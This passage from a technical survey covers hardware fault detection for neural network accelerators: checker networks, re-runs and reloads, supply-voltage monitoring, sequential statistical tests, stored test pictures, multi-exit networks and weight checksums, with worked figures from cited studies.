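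The extra work is k + ur, with r = 1, where k is the checker's size relative to the main network and u is the share of inputs on which the two networks disagree. Li, Li and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with three hypothetical checkers for a main network that is almost always right.

| Size of the checker | Disagreement | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 21% |
| 5% | 8% | 13% |
| 10% | 6% | 16% |

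The smallest checker causes the most work because it makes so many mistakes. To find the best size, the team makes every layer of the main network narrower by a factor α, which reduces the computation to about α². They approximate the rate of agreement as b − a/α, with a and b fitted to a few trained checkers. The extra work is then

α² + 1 − b + a/α

Setting the derivative, 2α − a/α², to zero gives α = ∛(a/2). On CIFAR-10 the fit gave a = 0.003 and b = 0.94, so the best checker has about 11% of the main network's width. The formula predicts about 10% extra work, and the measured figure was 9.2%.

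The team trains the checker to reproduce the main network's outputs, including its mistakes, since a shared mistake causes no re-run. They can also simplify the checker's task by merging classes that it often confuses, such as cat and dog. This saves re-runs, but the system cannot detect a fault that changes the output from dog to cat. The designer should therefore merge only classes whose confusion does little harm. In one setting on CIFAR-10, merging reduced the extra work from 9.2% to 6.9% and lowered harm-weighted coverage by less than one percentage point.

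The next table gives the results for random bit flips in 8-bit networks when all mistakes count equally. The range check flags activations more than 10% beyond the limits recorded on normal data.

| Dataset | Extra work | Faults caught by the checker | Faults caught by a range check |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.1% | 75.9% | 9.1% |
| German traffic signs | 2.6% | 94.9% | 3.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.4% | 80.8% | 13.0% |
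| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 36.8% | 83.0% | 12.7% |

The checker is far better than the range check on these networks, but it requires much more computation on difficult tasks because the networks disagree more often. On CIFAR-10, the two networks agreed on 91.6% of fault-free pictures, yet the system caught only 75.9% of the faults. This is probably because faults mostly change the labels of ambiguous pictures. For those pictures, the checker may already output the second most likely class, and a fault that changes the main network's output to the same class makes the networks agree on a wrong answer.

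A fault in the checker does less harm. It can cause needless re-runs, but the system still uses the main network's answer. The method also assumes that the same fault doesn't affect two consecutive runs. A flipped bit in a stored weight breaks this assumption because it stays flipped. Li, Li and colleagues argue that an attacker would need several minutes to flip the same bits again, but the attacker doesn't need to if they are still flipped. To clear such a fault, the system must reload the weights before the second run, as Cano-Páez and colleagues advise for their monitor.

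Reloading adds to r. If it takes as long as five inferences, r is 6, and with k = 0.01 and u = 0.1 the average work rises to 1.61 units. A doubtful inference then takes 7.01 units.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest using a smaller, optimised version of the main network for the second run. This lowers r, but the two versions may give different outputs even on sound hardware, so a mismatch would no longer prove that a fault occurred.

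### Repeating less of the work

A system can also save work by ignoring errors that do not matter. In *A Neural Network Based Fault Management Scheme for Reliable Image Processing*, Biasielli, Bolchini and colleagues apply this idea to satellite pictures. Their system runs each step of an image-processing program twice. Such systems usually repeat a step if even one pixel differs between the two runs. This one accepts small differences and passes larger ones to a small neural network, which classifies the picture as usable or unusable.

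One of the programs finds buildings in aerial photographs. The team counts a result as usable if the boxes around the buildings overlap the correct ones by at least 85%. In one step of this program, about 46% of the corrupted pictures were still usable, so the usual rule would have repeated the step needlessly for them. Accepting differences in up to 7% of the pixels avoided most of these repeats without letting an unusable picture through.

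On the two programs tested, the method took 14.89% and 34.72% less time than ordinary duplication. The system accepted about 0.3% and 1.6% of pictures even though they were unusable. These savings don't carry over directly to a monitored classifier, because the baseline already runs everything twice. The programs are also conventional image filters, and the neural network only judges their output. For a classifier, an error is harmless if the label stays the same, but a monitor with only one output to check can't determine whether the label has changed.

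*The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators* (2026) describes a chip for language models that uses a similar rule. A circuit records how large and how frequent the arithmetic errors are, and the chip repeats a calculation only when errors of that size and frequency are likely to reduce the model's performance noticeably.

Other designs repeat only part of an inference. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) presents a chip for satellites that divides each layer's work into small tiles. When its checker finds a mismatch between redundant results, the chip reloads the tile's inputs and recomputes the tile. This makes r much smaller than 1 and shortens the slowest case. If the mismatch persists, the chip tries again, so a permanent defect could keep it repeating unless something limits the number of attempts.

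*Emulated Integrity Replica* (2026) moves the check to a general-purpose processor on the same chip as the accelerator. Rechecking a whole dense layer, where every input connects to every output, would stop the accelerator for about 0.53 milliseconds. Checking only the 30% of multiplications most likely to matter takes about 0.17 milliseconds. In the tests, checking about 25% of the multiplications would have been enough to find every fault that changed a label, but the share may differ in other networks. Because the processor uses different circuits, a defect in the accelerator's multipliers should not affect the check.

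Changing the operating conditions between the runs can have the same benefit. In *Artificial neural networks for online error detection*, Vassiliadis, Parasyris and colleagues (2021) used small neural networks to check the results of ordinary programs on processors that run faster than is safe. When a check fails, the system repeats the task in a reliable configuration. With injected faults, the checks found 94.85% of the errors at an average overhead of 6.45%. On a real overclocked processor, the best check for each of four programs found between 29% and 93% of the errors. This wide range is a reason to be cautious about detection rates measured only with injected faults.

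### When the same hardware repeats its mistake

In the proton-beam test by Memon and colleagues, the neural network accelerator produced 39 consecutive "bird" labels on schedule for about 0.9 seconds, until the planned reload. Repeating an inference on the same hardware during that time would probably have confirmed the wrong answer.

The team did not deliberately re-run any picture, but all the pictures came from a pool of ten, so at least 29 of the 39 wrong answers were for a picture that the accelerator had already labelled a bird moments earlier. A system that compared two such answers would have found that they matched.

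The log contains only the top-ranked class, so it doesn't show whether the margins were narrow enough to trigger a re-run. The label changed between two inferences about 23 milliseconds apart. If a re-run had fallen in that gap, the first answer would have been correct and the second would have been "bird". A system that always accepts the second answer would then have replaced the right label with the wrong one.

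Memon and colleagues list several possible causes, including a corrupted constant in the stored model, a stuck arithmetic unit and damaged instructions that skipped some layers. Each recovery action resets only part of the system, so which action would help depends on the cause.

| Action before the next run | What it renews | What can remain wrong |
|---|---|---|
| none | the input and most intermediate results | stored weights, circuit configuration, other memory |
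| restart the program | the program's own memory | operating system, circuit configuration, external memory |
| reload the accelerator and the model | circuit configuration, accelerator memory, weights | operating system and the rest of memory |
| reboot | operating system and circuit configuration | permanent defects |
| switch the power off and on | the widest range of stored state | permanent defects |

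In this test, the planned reload renewed the circuit configuration and the weights, but the next block of inferences failed to finish. The same happened after the campaign's other case of wrong answers. So the record doesn't show whether reloading removed the cause of the wrong answers or whether they and the later failure shared a cause elsewhere in the system.

Memon and colleagues recommend starting with the smallest action that could clear the suspected fault and moving to a larger one only if the problem returns. They base this on what each action resets and did not compare recovery strategies experimentally. Checking whether an action worked requires an input whose correct answer is already known, because another agreement between two runs would be weak evidence.

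A second device with its own copy of the weights can expose a persistent fault in the first, but even healthy devices may differ slightly. *RACE-AIMC* (2026) reports that each analog accelerator, a chip that computes with continuous electrical quantities, tends to favour some classes because of small imperfections in how it was programmed. Running a picture again on the same chip repeats this bias. The method estimates this bias by averaging the difference between the chip's logits and those of a clean digital network over a set of pictures, then subtracts it from later results. Without such a correction, two analog chips could disagree because of their normal biases, even if neither has a new fault.

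## Adding up evidence over successive inferences

A persistent fault may remain after a re-run, but it also affects later inferences. A monitor can therefore leave a doubtful inference undecided and check the next ones. More alarms should follow if the hardware is faulty, while most later inferences should raise no alarm if the first one was false. This avoids repeating any inference, but it delays the verdict, which applies to the hardware rather than to any single output.

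### Detecting faults from the supply voltage

Transistors draw current when they switch, which makes a chip's supply voltage dip slightly. A flipped weight changes the values a network computes, and therefore which transistors switch. Meyers, Sadeghipour Roodsari and Tahoori (2026), in *Concurrent Fault Detection for Binary Neural Network Accelerators via On-Chip Voltage Monitoring*, use these dips to detect faults on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Their sensors sit beside the accelerator and have no connection to its data. A lower voltage slows signals down, so each sensor detects dips by measuring how long signals take to travel through the chip's wiring.

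A sensor takes 100 million readings per second, twice the accelerator's clock frequency. The detector cuts the readings from one inference into equal slices and adds up the readings in each slice. Every slice then casts a vote:

s_i = w_i · σ(α(x_i − τ_i))

Here x_i is the sum for slice i, τ_i is a threshold and w_i is the weight of the vote. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 as x_i passes the threshold, and α controls how steeply it rises. If the votes add up to more than a second threshold, the detector raises an alarm. The team trained the thresholds and weights on recordings with and without faults. On the chip, a comparison replaces σ, and every weight is a power of two, so the circuit can shift bits instead of multiplying. The detector took up about 0.1% of the smaller board's logic and four sensors took up 3.9%, although one sensor would be enough in use.

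Meyers and colleagues tested three binary networks. Two recognise handwritten digits and ran on a small board, the PYNQ-Z2. The third recognises traffic signs and ran on a larger board, the ZCU104. They either flipped 1% to 10% of the stored weights at random or held the outputs of some neurons at a fixed value (stuck-at faults). The table shows how many inferences the monitor needed to detect more than 99% of the faults with no false alarms in the tests. The figures for flipped weights are calculated from the detection times reported at 30 pictures per second.

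| Network | Accuracy without faults | 1% of weights flipped | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | Stuck-at faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 97.2% | 43 | 17 | 3 | 15–25 |
| Digits, convolutional | 97.2% | 30 | 10 | 7 | 3–5 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 98.0% | not detected in an acceptable time | 11 | 5 | 3 |

For the traffic-sign network, one inference was enough to detect every stuck-at fault, and the other two only removed false alarms. The team had trained the detector only on flipped weights, so its success with stuck-at faults suggests that it does not depend on one exact kind of damage. More damage did not always make detection easier, because when many neurons were stuck at once, their effects on the voltage sometimes interfered with each other.

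Even the mildest damage tested, flipping 1% of the weights, changes more than 3,300 bits in the fully connected network, which has about 334,000 weights. A particle strike might change only one bit, and the results don't show whether the voltage would reveal it. In the traffic-sign network, the monitor failed to detect flips in 1% of the weights, which lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

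The absence of false alarms is also limited evidence. The test set's 10,000 fault-free recordings make about 900 separate groups of 11. Finding no false alarms in 900 groups would show, with 95% confidence, only that the false-alarm rate per group is below about 0.3%.

### Nine alarms in eleven inferences

Meyers and colleagues combine inferences by adding up the scores of the last N and comparing the total with a threshold. Their example is a detector that flags 95% of inferences on faulty hardware and 36% on sound hardware. That false-alarm rate would make the detector almost useless on its own, so they require nine alarms in the last 11 inferences.

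If the inferences are independent and each raises an alarm with probability q, the chance of at least nine alarms is

Σ_(k=9..11) C(11, k) · q^k · (1 − q)^(11−k)

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k inferences out of 11. The next table compares this rule with some alternatives.

| Rule | Fault verdict on sound hardware | Fault verdict on faulty hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 alarm in 1 | 36% | 95% |
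| 5 in 5 | 0.6% | 77% |
| 8 in 10 | 0.6% | 98.8% |
| 9 in 11 | 0.3% | 98.5% |

The team aimed for a false-positive rate of 1% and gives 11 inferences as the minimum. By this calculation, requiring eight alarms in ten inferences would also meet that target.

A rate of 0.3% per group is still high for a device that runs all day. At 30 pictures per second, a camera produces about 9,800 separate groups of 11 per hour, so fault-free hardware would get about 25 fault verdicts an hour. A practical system would need a better detector or a stricter rule.

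In *Hardware-Aware Runtime Detection of Soft-Error Anomalies in DPU-Accelerated Neural Networks*, Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to the network's outputs. Their monitor evaluates each inference and then checks the decisions over a window, which reduces false positives but keeps the monitor sensitive to persistent faults.

Neither of these methods has an explicit low-confidence verdict. A designer could add one for windows with an intermediate number of alarms, such as 5 to 8 out of 11.

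### Wald's sequential test

A fixed window uses the same number of inferences whether the evidence is clear or mixed. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. After each observation, it accepts one hypothesis, accepts the other or requires another observation. For a fault monitor, the third outcome is a low-confidence verdict that later inferences resolve.

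The test keeps a running likelihood ratio of faulty to sound hardware, based on all the results so far. With the rates in the example, an alarm multiplies the ratio by 0.95/0.36, or 2.64, and a clear result multiplies it by 0.05/0.64, or 0.078. One clear result outweighs two alarms because faulty hardware rarely produces a clear result.

The designer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate α and miss rate β. The limits, as Lauritzen (2004), in *More on the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, derives them, are

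fault verdict if the ratio ≥ (1 − β)/α

no-fault verdict if the ratio ≤ β/(1 − α)

With α = 1% and β = 2%, the limits are 98 and 0.0202.

| Results so far | Likelihood ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 alarm | 2.6 | low-confidence |
| 4 alarms | 48 | low-confidence |
| 5 alarms | 128 | fault |
| 1 clear | 0.078 | low-confidence |
| 2 clear | 0.006 | no-fault |
| 1 alarm, 2 clear | 0.016 | no-fault |
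| 1 clear, 8 alarms | 184 | fault |

Five alarms in a row therefore give a fault verdict, and two clear results in a row give a no-fault verdict. On average, the test needs 3.7 inferences on sound hardware and 6.1 on faulty hardware. The rule of nine alarms in 11 inferences can also stop early, since three clear results make nine alarms impossible, but it would still need an average of 4.7 inferences on sound hardware and 9.4 on faulty hardware.

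The actual error rates in this example are about 0.7% for false alarms and 0.9% for misses. Both are below the targets because the ratio moves in jumps and usually passes a limit instead of landing on it, which Lauritzen calls overshoot. For instance, the fifth alarm takes the ratio from 48 to 128.

These are error rates per test, and a monitor that restarts after every verdict runs many tests. At 30 pictures per second, a monitor on sound hardware would complete about 29,000 tests an hour and give about 200 false fault verdicts. But the evidence from successive inferences multiplies, so a much stricter limit adds little delay. Lowering α from 1% to one in a billion raises the number of consecutive alarms required from five to 22, which take about 0.7 seconds. If the inferences were independent, a false fault verdict would then occur at most about once in four years of continuous use.

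### Faults that begin during the test

Wald's test assumes that the hardware is either sound or faulty for the whole sequence. In practice, a fault may begin after the monitor has recorded some clear results, which then count as evidence against a fault. In the example, this can raise the number of consecutive alarms needed for a fault verdict from five to nine. A cumulative-sum chart, a method from factory quality control, limits this delay by resetting the evidence to its starting value whenever it would fall below that value.

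In *Optimal Discrimination between Transient and Permanent Faults*, Pizza, Strigini and colleagues (1998) use Bayes' rule after each check of a computer module to update the probabilities that the module is sound, has a transient fault or has a permanent one. Before the next check, they adjust these probabilities for faults that may have occurred in the meantime.

In one of their examples, a processor repeats a task 20 times per second. Transient faults are ten times as common as permanent ones, and a permanent fault spoils 70% of the results. A first failed check raises the probability of a permanent fault to only about 25%, because a transient fault is the more likely cause. A second failure in a row raises it above 99%. These checks never raise false alarms, so one failure is far stronger evidence of a fault than one alarm from the voltage detector in the example above.

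After many successful checks, the probability of a permanent fault settles slightly above zero, since a fault may have just begun or may not have had a detectable effect yet, so a no-fault verdict on the hardware has to be renewed. The calculation also covers faults that appear only some of the time. In the processor example, the probability of a permanent fault eventually rises towards 100% if there are fewer than about 17 successes for every failure.

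Simpler methods count errors and act when the count passes a threshold. *Threshold-based mechanisms to discriminate transient from intermittent faults* (Chiaradonna, Di Giandomenico and Grandoni, 2000) analyses a family of such counters that designers can tune to the expected fault rates. *A new Heuristic to Discriminate Transient from Intermittent Faults* (1998) reports that one of these counters performed better and was easier to tune with two thresholds instead of one.

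### Similar frames are not independent

All the error rates for the voting rule and the sequential test assume that alarms on successive inferences are independent. BSI's *sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* similarly states that, in factory inspection, defects must occur randomly and independently. But successive video frames often show almost the same scene, so one false alarm will probably be followed by others.

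Suppose sound hardware still raises alarms on 36% of frames overall, but on 90% of the frames that directly follow an alarm. The chance that five consecutive frames all raise alarms is then 0.36 × 0.9⁴, or 24%, instead of the 0.6% expected if alarms were independent. The second alarm adds little evidence of a fault because it was likely even on sound hardware. If faulty hardware still raises alarms independently on 95% of frames, each alarm after the first should multiply the likelihood ratio by only 0.95/0.90, or 1.06. Five alarms would give a ratio of 3.3, far below the limit of 98.

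Unfamiliar scenes are a particular risk for the voltage method. Meyers reports in *Side-Channel Awareness in Neural Network FPGA Accelerators* that voltage profiles can also reveal inputs unlike the training data. Fog might therefore set off a long series of alarms on a chip with no fault.

Wald's test can still be used when successive inferences are dependent. Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues (2020) explain in *Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy* that Wald needed independence only to simplify the ratio and to guarantee that the test ends. The limits on the error rates still hold if the ratio is calculated from the joint probability of the whole sequence.

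Their method trains a neural network to estimate that ratio, assuming that each frame depends only on the previous N. With N = 1, it adds up the evidence from each pair of neighbouring frames and subtracts the evidence from the frame that two pairs share, so that no frame counts twice. On three video collections, it classified more accurately from fewer frames than the methods the team compared it with. The team did not test it on hardware faults. To use it for such faults, an engineer would need recordings of whole sequences with and without a persistent fault, including difficult scenes.

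Frames that look alike can still provide some new evidence about the hardware. In *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems*, Jha, Cui and colleagues point out that successive camera frames show nearly the same scene but differ greatly in their bits, so a persistent fault may corrupt them differently. They gave alternate frames to two copies of a driving program and compared the steering, throttle and brake commands. For GPU faults, 87% of the alarms were correct and the method caught 87% of the dangerous faults. Looking for sudden changes in a single copy's commands caught only 52% of the dangerous faults, and 17% of the alarms were correct.

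### Judging the hardware or one output

A transient fault that corrupts one inference leaves no evidence in the next. Suppose it raises an alarm with the usual probability of 95%, and the other ten inferences in the window are fault-free. The chance of reaching nine alarms is then about 0.6%, compared with 0.3% for a window without a fault. Wald's test would also usually end in a no-fault verdict, which would be right about the hardware, but the system may already have used a wrong label.

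A fault verdict on the hardware doesn't prove that any particular label was wrong. The traffic-sign network with 1% of its weights flipped still gave almost as many correct labels as before. The verdict is a reason to reload the weights or take the device out of service, and to doubt the labels produced since the fault began. Pizza and colleagues likewise separate the probability of a fault from the decision about what to do, because the best action also depends on things like how many spare parts a spacecraft has left.

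A monitor that waits for more evidence also exposes the system to wrong outputs. At 30 pictures per second, 11 inferences take 0.37 seconds and 43 take 1.43 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers about 5 metres in the first case and 20 metres in the second. A faster accelerator shortens the delay but doesn't change the number of inferences before the verdict. The proton-beam test by Memon and colleagues produced 39 wrong "bird" labels. If a monitor had raised an alarm on each of them, it would typically have let through five with the sequential test and about nine with the window rule before reaching a verdict. A monitor that needed 43 inferences would have been too late.

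The harm from those outputs depends partly on whether the same mistake persists from frame to frame. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) examines this for object detectors by injecting a permanent fault and tracking falsely detected and missed objects across video frames. If the system can't tolerate several wrong outputs in a row, it must hold outputs back or limit their effect until the monitor reaches a verdict.

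## Checks that leave the main computation running

A system can investigate a doubtful inference while it keeps processing new inputs. It can test the hardware with stored pictures, or take an answer from an earlier point in the same network or from a second network. A check avoids a pause completely only if it uses separate circuits, another device or time when the network would otherwise be idle. Even then, the doubtful output may have to wait for the result of the check.

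### Stored test pictures

A persistent fault also affects pictures whose fault-free labels the engineer already knows. *DOC*, the method of Turco and colleagues, uses such pictures as a follow-up to a simpler check. After each convolutional layer, the system adds up all the activations and compares the sum with

t₁ = μ + 6σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of this sum on fault-free pictures, taken from the layer with the largest mean. If a sum exceeds t₁, the system stops the inference and returns a fault verdict. (As with the box monitors, NaN needs a separate test.)

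If the inference passes, the system calculates Top2Diff from the logits. If the value is below a second threshold, the system runs a small library of test pictures through the same network and gives a fault verdict if any label is wrong. The low Top2Diff works like a low-confidence verdict, although the method has no explicit third verdict.

To choose the test pictures, the team recorded which pictures ResNet-20 mislabelled under each of the injected stuck-at faults. An algorithm then repeatedly picked the picture that exposed the most faults not yet covered. The table shows the results on pictures not used in the selection. A "dangerous" fault changes the label of at least one picture. The last column is calculated from the share of fault-free inputs that start the library, which is 5.525%.

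| Test pictures | Dangerous faults found | Wrong answers covered | Extra inferences per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.2% | 98.53% | 0 |
| 1 | 51.3% | 99.11% | 0.06 |
| 5 | 86.8% | 99.62% | 0.28 |
| 9 | 91.7% | 99.66% | 0.50 |
| 21 | 92.5% | 99.67% | 1.16 |

Checking the activation sums alone detected only a sixth of the dangerous faults, but those faults caused nearly all the wrong answers. Most were flips of the top exponent bit, which make the network misclassify almost every image. Each of the missed faults changes only a few labels.

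With 21 pictures, the library takes more computation on average than running every input twice. With five, it takes about a quarter as much as with 21 and covers almost as many wrong answers.

A low Top2Diff is also weak evidence of a fault, since it occurred in 5.5% of faulty inferences and 5.525% of fault-free ones. Most of the faulty inferences were harmless, so critical faults may produce it more often, but the test pictures still supply most of the evidence. An engineer could therefore run the test pictures on a fixed schedule instead. Running 21 of them after every 1,000 inputs would add 2.1% to the computation, but the system might use up to 1,000 answers from faulty hardware before the next test.

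Testing with stored pictures can detect only persistent faults, because a transient fault is gone before the network starts processing the first test picture. Turco and colleagues injected only permanent faults.

The tests also need the hardware that processes the live inputs. In the earlier camera example, a picture arrives every 25 milliseconds and an inference takes 20, which leaves 5 milliseconds idle. If the system can split a test into pieces that fit these gaps, 21 test pictures take 84 camera frames, or 2.1 seconds, and five take half a second. A second device can shorten this by taking over the live inputs while the tests run on the doubtful device, which has to run them itself because a test only checks the device it runs on.

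### Comparing the values behind the label

A test picture exposes more faults if the system compares the softmax values as well as the label. A flipped weight bit often changes these values slightly even when the label stays the same.

To select test pictures, engineers flip 1,000 random weight bits, one at a time, and record which of 1,200 or more candidate pictures show any change in their softmax values. On CLIP RN50, the smaller of the two CLIP models described earlier, the ten pictures affected by the most flips then exposed over 95% of new single-bit flips. Randomly chosen pictures exposed fewer than 60%, and a test based on labels alone exposed fewer than 20%. The flips that the ten pictures missed did not change any labels.

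Running the ten pictures once every 10,000 inputs adds 0.1% to the computation. The pause is short, but at 30 inputs per second a flipped bit could go undetected for more than five minutes.

The same test pictures can help to repair the damaged weight. If each 16-bit weight has a parity bit, the system can detect that a single bit has changed, but not which one. It then flips the bits of the damaged weight one at a time, running a test picture after each flip, until the softmax output matches the stored values. This takes at most 16 runs.

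If fault-free hardware repeats its calculations exactly, a mismatch is strong evidence that a stored value has changed. It is much weaker evidence that a label was wrong, because only about 5% of the combinations of picture and flipped bit in the selection tests changed a label.

### Tests inside the chip

Testing the arithmetic circuits can take much less time than a whole inference. Many accelerators use a systolic array, a grid of small units that multiply and add as numbers pass through it. The array holds one block of weights, called a tile, at a time.

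Peltekis, Nicopoulos and Dimitrakopoulos (2025), in *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays*, test the array after loading each tile and before using it. They feed in four fixed patterns, using the weights already loaded. With 1 at every input, each column should output the sum of its weights. If a column holds 3, −1 and 5, it should output 7, and adding the stored value −7 should give 0.

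The next pattern feeds in −1 everywhere and subtracts one more, which gives −8. In binary, −8 is 7 with every bit inverted, so each output bit should be 0 under one of these two patterns and 1 under the other. A bit stuck at either value will cause a mismatch. The other two patterns check whether the units select the right inputs and pass them on correctly.

In simulations with three image networks, the patterns found about 94% of the permanent stuck-at faults. The test took four clock cycles per tile, lengthened inference by 0.5% to 2% and added 3% to the array's area. It still pauses the main computation, but only for a few billionths of a second per tile. Most of the missed faults were inside multipliers, on paths that the loaded weights did not activate. Such faults are unlikely to affect the current tile but could affect a later one, so the chip repeats the test for each tile.

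*HyCA* (2021) describes a check that runs without pausing the main computation. A small separate unit goes through the main array one element at a time, repeats part of each element's work and compares the results. As the array reads its inputs and weights, the chip copies them into extra registers, so the checking unit does not compete with the array for memory. For an array of 32 by 32 elements, a full scan takes 1,056 clock cycles, about a microsecond at 1 GHz. Once the unit finds a faulty element, it can recompute that element's results and overwrite the wrong ones.

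The method requires additional circuits, which need their own protection because it assumes that the checking unit is correct. The scan is also unlikely to catch a transient fault, since it examines only a small part of the array at any moment.

Tests and normal programs can also take turns on the same circuits. In *Non-interfering On-line and In-field SoC Testing*, Strauch (2024) adds registers that divide the logic into stages, so that several independent programs can use different stages at once. One of these programs can be a self-test. The normal programs keep running during the test, but it uses capacity that they could otherwise use.

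### Extra exits in the same network

A multi-exit network has small classifiers, called exits, attached to some of its intermediate layers. For an easy picture, the network can stop at an early exit if the highest softmax probability there is above a threshold, and skip the remaining layers. The exits also provide some redundancy, because a fault late in the network does not affect the earlier exits.

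*MENDNet* (Kundu, Haque and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule that uses this redundancy together with the energy score. The network accepts an exit's label if both the probability and the energy exceed their thresholds. If only the energy is high enough, it stores the label and continues. For the image classifier VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the thresholds were 50% for probability and 8 for energy. The values below are invented.

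| Exit | Label | Highest probability | Energy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | car | 45% | 10 | store "car" and continue |
| 2 | car | 48% | 9 | store "car" and continue |
| 3 | truck | 95% | 4 | reject "truck" and return "car" |

A rule based on probability alone would have accepted "truck". The energy rule returns a usable label but reports no fault, even if a damaged classifier at exit 3 caused the low energy. The rule reports a fault only when no exit has enough energy, and then returns the label with the highest energy. Kundu and colleagues interpret low energy at every exit as damage before the first exit, but an unfamiliar picture could have the same effect.

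The rule does not pause the network, because a doubtful picture only continues through layers it would go through in an ordinary network anyway. Like the uncertainty fingerprint, the energy check needs only one pass.

*EPSILON* keeps the probability threshold but replaces the energy rule with a check of the stored weights. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the picture through the exits in order. If one has a probability above the threshold, return its label and report no fault.
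2. If every exit is below the threshold, compare the pattern of zero and non-zero weights in each layer with the pattern stored before deployment.
3. If a layer's pattern differs by more than its threshold T, report a fault and replace the layer's outlying weights.
4. Run the final exit again with the corrected weights and return its label.

Low probability at every exit can be read as a low-confidence verdict, which the weight check then resolves. The threshold for a layer is

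T = (m + α) · σ

where σ is the normal standard deviation of the layer's weights, α is the layer's importance between 0 and 1, and m is 3. Suppose the weights have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and α is 0.8. T is then 0.19. If the layer's pattern has triggered an alarm, the algorithm replaces a weight of 0.9 with the nearest value that the stored quartiles allow, but leaves one of 0.15 unchanged.

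*EPSILON* presents α as a way to protect important layers better, but the formula seems to do the opposite, because a larger α raises the threshold and an important layer must then deviate further before the algorithm reports a fault.

The next table gives the accuracy of VGG16 on CIFAR-10 with approximate multipliers and weight bits stuck at 1.

| Location of the faults | Share of weights affected | Ordinary network | Probability and energy rule | *EPSILON* |
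|---|---|---|---|---|
| final classifier | 50% | 18.8% | 83.1% | 89.7% |
| middle of the network | 50% | 10.2% | 81.9% | 87.0% |
| first layer | 10% | 77.7% | 69.7% | 85.8% |
| first layer | 50% | 10.2% | 19.9% | 25.8% |

Both methods work well against damage late in the network and poorly against heavy damage to the first layer, because every exit depends on that layer. Kundu and colleagues found that, on exact hardware, VGG16 kept an accuracy of 92.3% under their rule with half the weights in the final classifier damaged, but only 17.3% with the same damage to the first layer. They chose the thresholds that gave the best average accuracy under the injected faults, so the rule may do less well against other kinds of damage.

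These are also extreme faults, with at least a tenth of the weights in a layer wrong. A single damaged weight would hardly change a layer's overall pattern. The figures measure accuracy, so they don't show how often the fault reports were correct.

*EPSILON* reports an average inference time of 95 milliseconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 192 for the ordinary network, because easy pictures leave at an early exit. A doubtful picture passes through the whole network, waits for the weight check and then goes through the network again, so it takes longer than a simple re-run. The method therefore makes pauses less frequent but does not remove them. It also skips the check whenever any exit gives a confident answer, even if a fault has made that answer wrong.

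### A second network that keeps answering

*NAPER* (Rajagede, Santriaji and colleagues, 2025) uses two networks with the same structure but separately trained weights. Normally the system averages their outputs, which is more accurate than using either network alone. When one network is damaged, the system uses the other's output while repairing the damaged one.

For every pair of corresponding weights, the system stores their sum:

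δ = θ₁ + θ₂

Before each inference, the system checks layer by layer whether θ₁ + θ₂ still equals δ. Suppose θ₁ is 0.5 and θ₂ is −0.25, so δ is 0.25. If a bit flip changes θ₁ to 8, the sum becomes 7.75 and no longer matches δ. The mismatch reveals a fault but not its location, since θ₁, θ₂ or δ could be wrong. The system then compares each network's checksum for that layer, which is the total of the layer's weights, with a stored value. If the first network's checksum is wrong, the system restores θ₁ as δ − θ₂, which gives 0.5 again. For some values, floating-point rounding could leave a small error unless the program adds the raw bits as integers.

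The mismatch in the sums resembles a low-confidence verdict because it doesn't show which network to trust until the checksums are compared. But a mismatch proves that something in memory has changed, whereas a low Top2Diff often has a harmless cause.

The scheduler first ensures that the healthy network can finish before the deadline, then uses any time left before the next input to restore the damaged weights. If that time is too short for the whole repair, the scheduler continues it in later gaps between inputs. A repaired network rejoins only after passing another check.

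The team tested this on a Jetson Nano, a small computer for running neural networks. They supplied pictures at four frames per second and injected many bit flips at five random moments during 50 frames. The system met every deadline, but its accuracy dipped while only one network was working. A system that reloaded damaged weights from disk missed some deadlines. With MobileNetV3 on CIFAR-100, the two networks together reached 64.3% accuracy, compared with 57.1% for one, so accuracy might drop by about seven percentage points during a repair.

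The traditional alternative, triple modular redundancy, takes a majority vote among three identical copies of the network. Rajagede and colleagues found their own system about 40% faster because it detects a fault with one comparison instead of two. Both need about three times the memory of an unprotected network. Their system produces answers without interruption, but it checks the weights before every inference, and this check can take up to 20 times as long as a repair.

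The protection covers only stored weights, so if an arithmetic unit makes a mistake, all the sums still match. The system also cannot restore a layer if bit flips have damaged both networks' copies of it. Because the deadlines are based on measured running times rather than a proven upper limit, Rajagede and colleagues recommend the method only for systems that can tolerate an occasional late answer.

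### What to do with the doubtful output

While a check is running, the system can hold the output, release it provisionally, reuse the previous answer or switch to a fallback.

Holding an output is the safest choice if the deadline allows it. *Safe-NEureka* does this inside the chip with a redundancy mode, in which two halves of the array calculate the same tile and the chip writes the result to memory only if they agree. In simulations, this prevented 96% of faulty runs but reduced throughput by 48%. For less critical tasks, the two halves can process different tiles, which reduces throughput by only about 5%. In the camera example, the system could hold an output for at most 10 milliseconds without missing its deadline.

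Provisional release suits actions that the system can reverse. A car might slow gently in response to a provisional "pedestrian" label but wait for a no-fault verdict before braking hard. The label must be marked as provisional, and the software that receives it must be able to cancel any action it has started.

Reusing the previous answer works only while the scene has hardly changed. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 35 centimetres between two camera frames. Running 21 test pictures in the idle gaps would take 2.1 seconds, during which the car would travel 29 metres. If the fault is persistent, the previous answer may also be wrong, as in the run of "bird" labels from the irradiated board.

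A fallback can be another network or a safe action such as stopping the vehicle. In their 2021 study of range checks, Geissler and colleagues assume that such a fallback or a quick re-run is available whenever NaN or infinity appears. Under that assumption, these errors make the system less available but not less safe. The assumption is doubtful when a false alarm makes a car stop on a motorway.

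The choice between holding and provisional release can be added to the earlier cost calculation. Let D be the expected harm from a wrong output before the check finishes, and H the harm caused by holding an output back. If the check always finds the fault, provisional release costs R + pD and holding costs R + H. Holding is better when

p > H/D

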